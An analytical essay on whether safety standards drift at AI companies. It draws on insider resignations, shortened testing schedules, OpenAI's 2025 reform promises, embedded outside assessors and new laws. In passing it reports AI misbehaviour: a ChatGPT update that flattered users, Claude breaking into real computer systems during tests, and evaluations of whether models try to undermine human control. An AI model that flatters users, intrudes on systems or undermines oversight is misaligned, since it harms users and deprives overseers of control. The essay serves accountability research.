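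Even the published scores are hard to combine into a longer series. In the May card, GPT-5.3 Instant gave acceptable replies about self-harm to simulated users 92.4% of the time. When OpenAI ran both GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the August card, Sol did clearly better, scoring 90.1% to GPT-5.3's 81.6%. Comparing Sol's score with the May figure would wrongly suggest a decline. OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change, and that its scores for an older model come from the latest version of that model. A reader therefore can't tell whether GPT-5.3's score fell because the test became harder or because the model changed under the same name.

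## What insiders report

Insiders can describe what staff thought when they made a decision, which company documents and test scores seldom show. But while someone who resigns over falling standards can report the decline, colleagues who now regard the lower standard as normal see nothing to report. Public testimony is therefore likely to reveal more about disagreements and deliberate choices than about gradual drift.

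### Safety work at OpenAI

Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He also co-led its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control future systems more capable than humans. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*. According to Lawfare, OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing power to the team, but Leike said the team had recently been "struggling for compute".

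OpenAI defended its safety practices. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, left the same week but said he was confident that the company would build safe and beneficial AI (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

Barkett and colleagues treat public departures like Leike's as signs of structural secrecy, in which safety concerns fail to reach the people who decide. Leike's account doesn't fit that explanation well. He was an executive and had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time". They knew what he thought and gave other work priority, which is closer to a deliberate choice, even if the change he described was gradual.

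William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities, but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". Most concretely, he said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. If true, this was a serious weakness, but it doesn't show a decline, because OpenAI's security may have been no better before.

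Better evidence of structural secrecy comes from a former employee who wrote to the newsletter Obsolete in April 2025. The person said that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was never clear what OpenAI had promised, whether anyone had done it or who was responsible. Frequent changes of staff may have made this worse. Of five senior employees on the safety committee that OpenAI announced in May 2024, only two still held similar jobs eleven months later. Two heads of the team that tests for catastrophic risks also left that post in that time. One of them, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, became an "intern" on a healthcare team and made no public complaint. Safety norms can drift even when nobody leaves angry, because a successor may not know why a rule exists.

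David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He called the company's culture "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures are getting bigger as systems become more capable.

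According to a Chinese account of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, Robinson wrote that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying or nuclear reactors from melting down. He also wrote that monitoring software once raised an alarm about a model in training, but it took two and a half hours for a person to stop the run. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

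Robinson's main complaint could be true even if no rule has loosened. If a company stays exactly as careful while its products become more dangerous, the public will be less safe, but comparing the company's old and new rules won't show this.

### From months of testing to days

Several insiders have complained that OpenAI gives safety testers too little time. In July 2024 the Washington Post, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, cited three people who said staff had felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. The tests were the first big chance to apply the company's new Preparedness Framework, and testers had to fit them into one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

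A member of the team responsible for the tests agreed that the schedule had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed and arranged for evaluators in several cities to be ready. It had also agreed with managers that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that had already passed. That was a sensible precaution, and the Post reported no danger that the tests had missed. Still, the team concluded, "Let's not do it again", and OpenAI said it would allow more time in future.

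Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine o3, OpenAI's newest model, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called this "reckless" and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Windows Central adds that testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, insiders also objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions that engineers then developed further.

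Johannes Heidecke, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, answered that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. A spokesperson told Obsolete that it was not "very fair" to say that OpenAI had reduced testing.

Shorter testing can be as thorough as longer testing only if it is much more efficient. If testers have a 2% chance each working day of discovering a particular dangerous ability, they have a 91% chance of finding it over 120 days, or roughly six months (1 − 0.98¹²⁰), but only about a 10% chance over five days. To get back to 91% in five days, they would need a 38% chance each day, 19 times the original rate. Software might achieve that for a fault that a fixed set of prompts can reveal, but it is less likely to for one that an expert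 finds by trying unusual ideas.

These two reports come closer than most public evidence to the pattern at NASA. Staff were unhappy with a compressed schedule, the company promised to do better, and within a year testers described another compressed schedule. But nobody has published a record of who approved the schedule for o3 or what they thought of it. The schedule may also have been a deliberate response to competition. In January 2025, Altman said he would bring forward some releases in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek (Fortune, 2025).

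### Disagreements and deliberate decisions

In 2020, while users of the companion app Replika were becoming attached to its chatbots, Gretchen Krueger tested how OpenAI's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Employees argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let Replika use the technology. Some, including Krueger, thought it was risky, while others said adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together and OpenAI banned adult content, so the cautious side largely prevailed. A company whose standards are eroding can still tighten some of them after a warning.

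Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. He accused the company of "recklessly racing" to be first to build artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that his only specific complaint in a New York Times article was about Microsoft, which some employees believed had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Kokotajlo judged OpenAI's strategy more than he described how its standards changed.

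Steven Adler, the former safety researcher, announced his departure in January 2025 and called the race to AGI a risky gamble. Obsolete quotes him as "overall happy" with the April update to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by narrowing its promise that it would test model versions specially trained for misuse. His complaint is about one decision, and anyone can check it by comparing the old and updated frameworks.

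At Anthropic, the most detailed criticism came from Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" the stakes, while Anthropic's understood the danger but felt "locked in a race to get there first".

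Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Both think the risk is enormous, which makes their accounts close to the opposite of drift. In Vaughan's theory, people go ahead because they have come to think the risk is acceptable or small.

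Former employees of xAI describe an even plainer choice. In February 2026, one told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The same person said Elon Musk had deliberately pushed for a less restricted Grok because he saw safety measures as censorship. Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety", as MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026) reports. That could mean that every engineer takes responsibility for safety, or that nobody has the job of stopping a launch. In June 2026, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued the company. He alleges that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

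Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she did not think advertising was wrong in itself, but feared that OpenAI was repeating Facebook's mistakes. Researchers could test her forecast of drift by following OpenAI's advertising rules over the next few years. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned that same month. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reports that he wrote that people there found it hard to let their values "govern our actions". His resignation is harder to use as evidence because the quoted passages don't mention a specific rule that changed.

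### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave a company in protest are more likely to speak publicly than people who leave for a better job or stay because they are satisfied. If 20 of 1,000 employees resign over safety and publish their reasons, the public will read 20 alarming accounts, whether the other 980 are worried or content.

Legal and financial pressures can also keep criticism private. In 2024, current and former staff of several AI companies signed an open letter, which Saunders attached to his testimony, saying that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. They asked companies not to enforce bans on "disparagement" and not to punish critics by interfering with their "vested economic benefit", such as company shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported on OpenAI's agreements, the company said it was removing some of the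 more onerous terms. Because specific evidence is often confidential, these agreements could explain why many public accusations are vague, but that doesn't mean the missing evidence would be damning.

Money can influence testimony in either direction. An employee with shares has a reason to protect the company's reputation, and in September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Someone who has already sold shares can afford to speak. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article, reports that some online critics of Robinson therefore demanded that people who resign on grounds of conscience disclose how much they have made. Knowing about a witness's shares would help readers judge the witness's motives, but the truth of a claim about testing times does not depend on those motives.

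The same article reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers shortly before Robinson's essay appeared. The company said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, responded that the public needed to know what kind of information it was. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more reluctant to discuss safety.

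Memory is another problem. Leike wrote about OpenAI's priorities the day after he left, but Krueger described her 2020 fears in 2025, after lawsuits had linked ChatGPT to several deaths. Outcome bias can affect such recollections, and people may remember their own warnings as clearer than they were. The memos and Slack messages from 2020 would be better evidence.

### Staff who think practice has improved

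Heidecke is probably the best public witness for improvement, since he stayed at OpenAI and was responsible for much of the work. In June 2025 he gave a talk inside the company about protecting vulnerable ChatGPT users. He told the New York Times that colleagues sought him out afterwards to say how much this mattered, and that some described the difficulties of relatives or friends and offered to help. Their response suggests that the workforce had not come to accept harm to users as normal. The later test results for delusions and mania also suggest that his team made progress.

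As head of the department, Heidecke has an obvious interest in saying it works well, but he also knows more than an outsider about how OpenAI runs its tests. The disagreement over testing time is partly about what to count. He points to the efficiency of the process, while critics count the days people have to investigate something unexpected. Both accounts could be accurate.

According to Nolan, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also argue that safety and capability need not conflict, because more powerful models are usually better at following users' intentions. They concede that these models' failures can be more severe. Robinson's objection could therefore still hold, since a model that misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much damage each time is five times as harmful overall.

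### Interviews and surveys

Researchers can learn more about ordinary practice from current employees. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches. Managers rewarded measurable results, and ethics is difficult to measure. Frequent reorganisations separated workers from the colleagues and knowledge they depended on. Raising a problem carried personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

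Former OpenAI staff describe similar obstacles, which makes it less likely that the complaints come only from a few unhappy people. But the interviews can't show whether conditions had got worse. People who choose to work on ethics may also think almost any company should give it more attention.

*It's about Power* (2023), by Widder and colleagues, covered software engineers more broadly, with 115 survey responses and 21 interviews across five continents. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Insecure personal circumstances and their employers' incentives limited what they could do about these concerns, so silence from employees is weak evidence that they approve.

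Letters and surveys have gathered opinions from more people, but they don't directly measure whether companies' safety norms have eroded. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The number of signatures shows how many people agreed and were willing to say so, but not how many read the letter and declined to sign. A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about the chance of extinction, and the typical answer was 5%. The survey asked about the future of AI, not whether companies had recently shortened their safety tests.

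An anonymous survey that asked all staff the same questions every six months could measure drift much more directly. It should ask about events, such as whether a launch date had cut short a test, because people's idea of what counts as "unsafe" can change. It could also describe an imaginary test result and ask whether respondents would approve the launch. With 200 respondents per round, a rise in approval from 30% to 40% would just reach statistical significance.

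The survey would also need to follow individuals, using codes that the company could not trace. Suppose 30 of 100 employees would block that imaginary launch, and ten of the 30 resign. The share who would block it falls from 30% to 22% (20/90) because cautious staff have left, although nobody has changed their mind. If the same people had stayed and changed their answers, researchers could ask them why. Someone who had learned could point to new evidence, while someone who had drifted might say only that the last few launches went fine.

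## Measures against erosion and how well they work

Hardly anyone has measured whether the usual safeguards against slipping standards work at AI companies. Most of the evidence comes from older industries, and the rest comes from what OpenAI and Anthropic have published since 2025.

### Fixed baselines and tests that block a launch

When a company compares each version with the same baseline, many small losses show up as one large one. OpenAI compared versions of ChatGPT and found that GPT-5.6 Sol handled self-harm worse than the June update, but it released Sol anyway. A baseline does little to prevent erosion unless the company has also decided what to do when a version falls below it.

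One possible rule is that no version may score worse than the best so far. Because scores vary by chance, this rule can fail a version that is just as safe as the earlier ones. Suppose ten versions all give unsafe replies to 5% of prompts. On a test of 1,000 prompts, the best score among the ten will typically be about 3.9%, so an equally safe eleventh version will probably score about a percentage point worse and fail. A company that has kept the best-scoring version can avoid this problem by retesting it alongside the new one on fresh prompts.

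Launch-blocking tests also produce false alarms. If a company has 20 independent tests and each fails a safe version 5% of the time, 64% of safe versions will fail at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Managers will soon get used to overriding the tests, as Mulloy did with the launch constraint on the shuttle's O-rings. The company could repeat each failed test and block the launch only after a second failure. This would block about 5% of safe versions, but a test that catches a fault 80% of the time would then catch it only 64% of the time.

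### What OpenAI promised after April 2025

After OpenAI withdrew the update that made its model flatter users, it published a list of reforms. These reforms are the closest thing to a public test of such measures at an AI company.

| Promise of May 2025 | Public evidence since then | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Scores for GPT-5, but none in the GPT-5.5 or August 2026 system cards | At first, now unclear |
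| Let behaviour problems block a launch, even if A/B tests look good | No public example of a blocked launch | Unproven |
| Give more weight to staff who try the model by hand | No published records of their advice or its effect | Unknown |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase "in some cases" | The wording does not commit OpenAI to one for any particular update | Hard to break |
| Improve offline and A/B tests | Harder tests based on real conversations, but unexplained conflicts with A/B results | Partly |
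| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Release notes, and system cards that admit to regressions | Largely, as far as outsiders can tell |

OpenAI's most important promise was to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when user data looked good. Yet it launched both GPT-5.3 Instant and Sol despite worse offline results on self-harm, relying partly on trials with real users. This came close to what it had promised not to do, though it was better than the April decision because the trials measured bad replies as well as popularity.

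OpenAI's record is best on the promises that involve publishing something. It may have put more effort into these because people would notice a failure. Or it may have kept the others equally well in private, since a company has little reason to advertise a model it decided not to release.

### Dissent, vetoes and waivers

Barkett and colleagues propose that companies record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them up through people who are not under pressure to ship. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar procedure for its staff, in which a panel reviews the objection and a senior official replies. If a manager at OpenAI had been required in April 2025 to explain in writing why a good A/B result outweighed the testers' unease, the manager might have noticed that flattery would produce that result. Written answers would also preserve evidence of who knew what, which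 a company's lawyers may dislike because plaintiffs would ask to see it.

Barkett and colleagues also recommend premortems, in which staff imagine before a launch that it has failed badly and work out why. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked people to assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Premortems could therefore counteract the false assurance that comes from a run of successes, but the experiment did not test whether less confident people make better decisions.

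An objection carries more weight if the person who makes it can stop the launch. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Banks provide some evidence that a powerful safety team helps. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) rated large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk managers. Groups with high ratings before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it. But cautious banks may be more likely to appoint strong risk managers, so the appointments may not have caused the difference.

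After the loss of Columbia, investigators recommended that NASA put an independent engineering authority in charge of all waivers. Foam came off the fuel tank again on the next flight, in July 2005. It missed the shuttle, but NASA kept the fleet on the ground for about a year. All 22 flights after Columbia returned safely, but this is weak evidence that safety improved. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, NASA would have had a 68% chance of 22 safe flights. The grounding is better evidence, because NASA treated a near miss as a warning. However, the memory of seven recent deaths may have influenced that decision as much as any new authority did.

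A veto can also make users less safe. If OpenAI's October 2025 update helped people in distress as much as the company says, each extra week of review would have kept them on the worse model for another week. A safety team that is blamed for harm but not for over-refusal will tend to block too much. Managers could reduce this bias by judging the team on both.

Expiry dates stop an exception from becoming permanent by default. American airlines may fly with certain equipment out of order, but usually have to repair it within three, ten or 120 days, depending on the item. An AI company could release a model that failed a test on condition that it fixes the fault within 60 days or goes back to the previous version. NASA's waivers of the O-ring constraint covered one flight at a time, but Mulloy issued another for the next. So someone other than the manager who wants the release should have to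 approve any extension.

### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them, as supervisors do at some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun work with "employee-like access". Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

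Most outside testing used to take place just before a model's release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures and monitoring, and an assessor who works inside the company is more likely to notice when staff have stopped following a procedure.

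The terms vary a good deal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR's arrangement with Anthropic. The details of the OpenAI pilots come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
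|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine human control | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

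Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will tell the public which requests OpenAI declined and give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but considers it well short of Altman's pledge.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. That is a serious gap, because the behaviour team discussed its worries about the April 2025 update in a Slack channel. Under the present terms, assessors could have read the test results and still missed that conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

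The first assessments at OpenAI also focus on models in training and internal use, so they are unlikely to show whether ChatGPT's rules on medicines or self-harm have become looser.

### What outside review has found

METR was reviewing Anthropic's Risk Reports before it got employee-like access. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

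Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August report for METR. They worked only from the internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. They thought Anthropic was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker.

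The evaluators saw much more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. The private version of the same report called a higher factor plausible.

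An outside reader therefore caught a public statement that was more confident than the private one. Such a gap might be the first sign of structural secrecy or self-interest. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redaction. The public can therefore learn METR's conclusion but cannot check much of the reasoning.

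Preparing for an outside review can also turn up problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting material for METR's review in August found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

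The duty to publish regular Risk Reports may have a similar effect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automated filters. Anthropic's report made the gap public, but the company had gone most of a year without noticing it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can take back any powers METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where such ties could disqualify an auditor.

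An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors' dependence on the companies they check affects what they report. Factories there chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo and colleagues (2013) moved some factories to a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. OpenAI is not paying Transluce, which removes one source of pressure. But AI companies still choose their assessors, and may not invite back one who embarrasses them.

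Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Her objection is strong for that risk but weaker for everyday guardrails, because an assessor can already count how often two versions of a chatbot give dangerous advice about medicines.

### Reporting incidents without blame

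In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, exists to spread warnings about safety problems. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and looks for patterns. If someone reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence for it. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

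People have sent more than two million reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, so the protection it offers evidently persuades them to admit mistakes. It is much harder to say how many lives this has saved, because aircraft, radar and training improved over the same decades. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, since it rises when staff become more willing to report. A report achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it. In November 2018, a pilot reported that the 737 MAX's manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", four months before the aircraft's second crash.

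Barkett and colleagues want a similar system for AI. It would be especially useful for near misses, such as a test that almost failed to stop a dangerous release, because companies have no commercial reason to share them. But AI engineers have no licence that a regulator could promise not to suspend. They have more to fear from their employer and its confidentiality agreements, so an AI version would need to protect them legally from both.

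### Laws and lawsuits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement addresses the gaps Zhu found in companies' changelogs. However, the company initially decides which changes are material, and a series of small changes might never count as material.

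The act also protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting those risks. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so an employee who warned that a chatbot flattered lonely people would probably have to rely on older, more general laws.

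Another 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will be difficult to interpret, because the repeated referrals that OpenAI cites in the Raine case would look like diligence by this measure.

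Both laws are too new for anyone to know whether they have prevented harm. Lawsuits have a longer record, and those against Meta led to an independent auditor and new limits for teenagers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses the suits that eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June.

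The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with violence and suicide, and argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent. They also accuse it of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents, and that claim refers to the kind of failure seen in the Hugging Face incident. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

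If the states win, the expected penalty for letting standards slip will rise. Even if they lose, they may obtain internal messages that show whether a decision was drift, learning or deliberate choice. But the main claim concerns what OpenAI told the public, so other companies could protect themselves by publishing fewer safety commitments, or none. Courts are also slow. The states' case against Meta took almost three years to reach trial, and ChatGPT's default model has changed many times in a similar period.

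### When a remedy wears out

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) examines serious errors at drug companies. It argues that such an error turns a company's attention to safety, but that over time other goals such as innovation regain their importance, the lesson fades, and another serious error becomes more likely. OpenAI's behaviour after April 2025 looks somewhat similar. It promised reforms in May and set a growth target in October. But it also kept improving its tests, and the continuing lawsuits have made the episode hard to forget.

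A company can also keep a procedure after staff have stopped thinking about it. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist at eight hospitals around the world, and deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. When Urbach and colleagues (2014) examined 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted checklists, deaths had fallen only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be chance. Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve, but some surgeons also suspected that staff told to use a checklist ticked the boxes without having the conversations it was supposed to prompt.

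A company can test whether its safety reviews work by giving reviewers a fault and seeing whether they catch it. In 2015, American officials learned that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the screeners' daily routine looked thorough. METR has run a similar test on OpenAI's monitoring software. OpenAI could test its launch reviews by submitting HH, the model version it withdrew in April 2025, under a new name. Staff would soon learn to recognise HH, so the company would have to keep training new models with different faults and keep them separate from models awaiting release.
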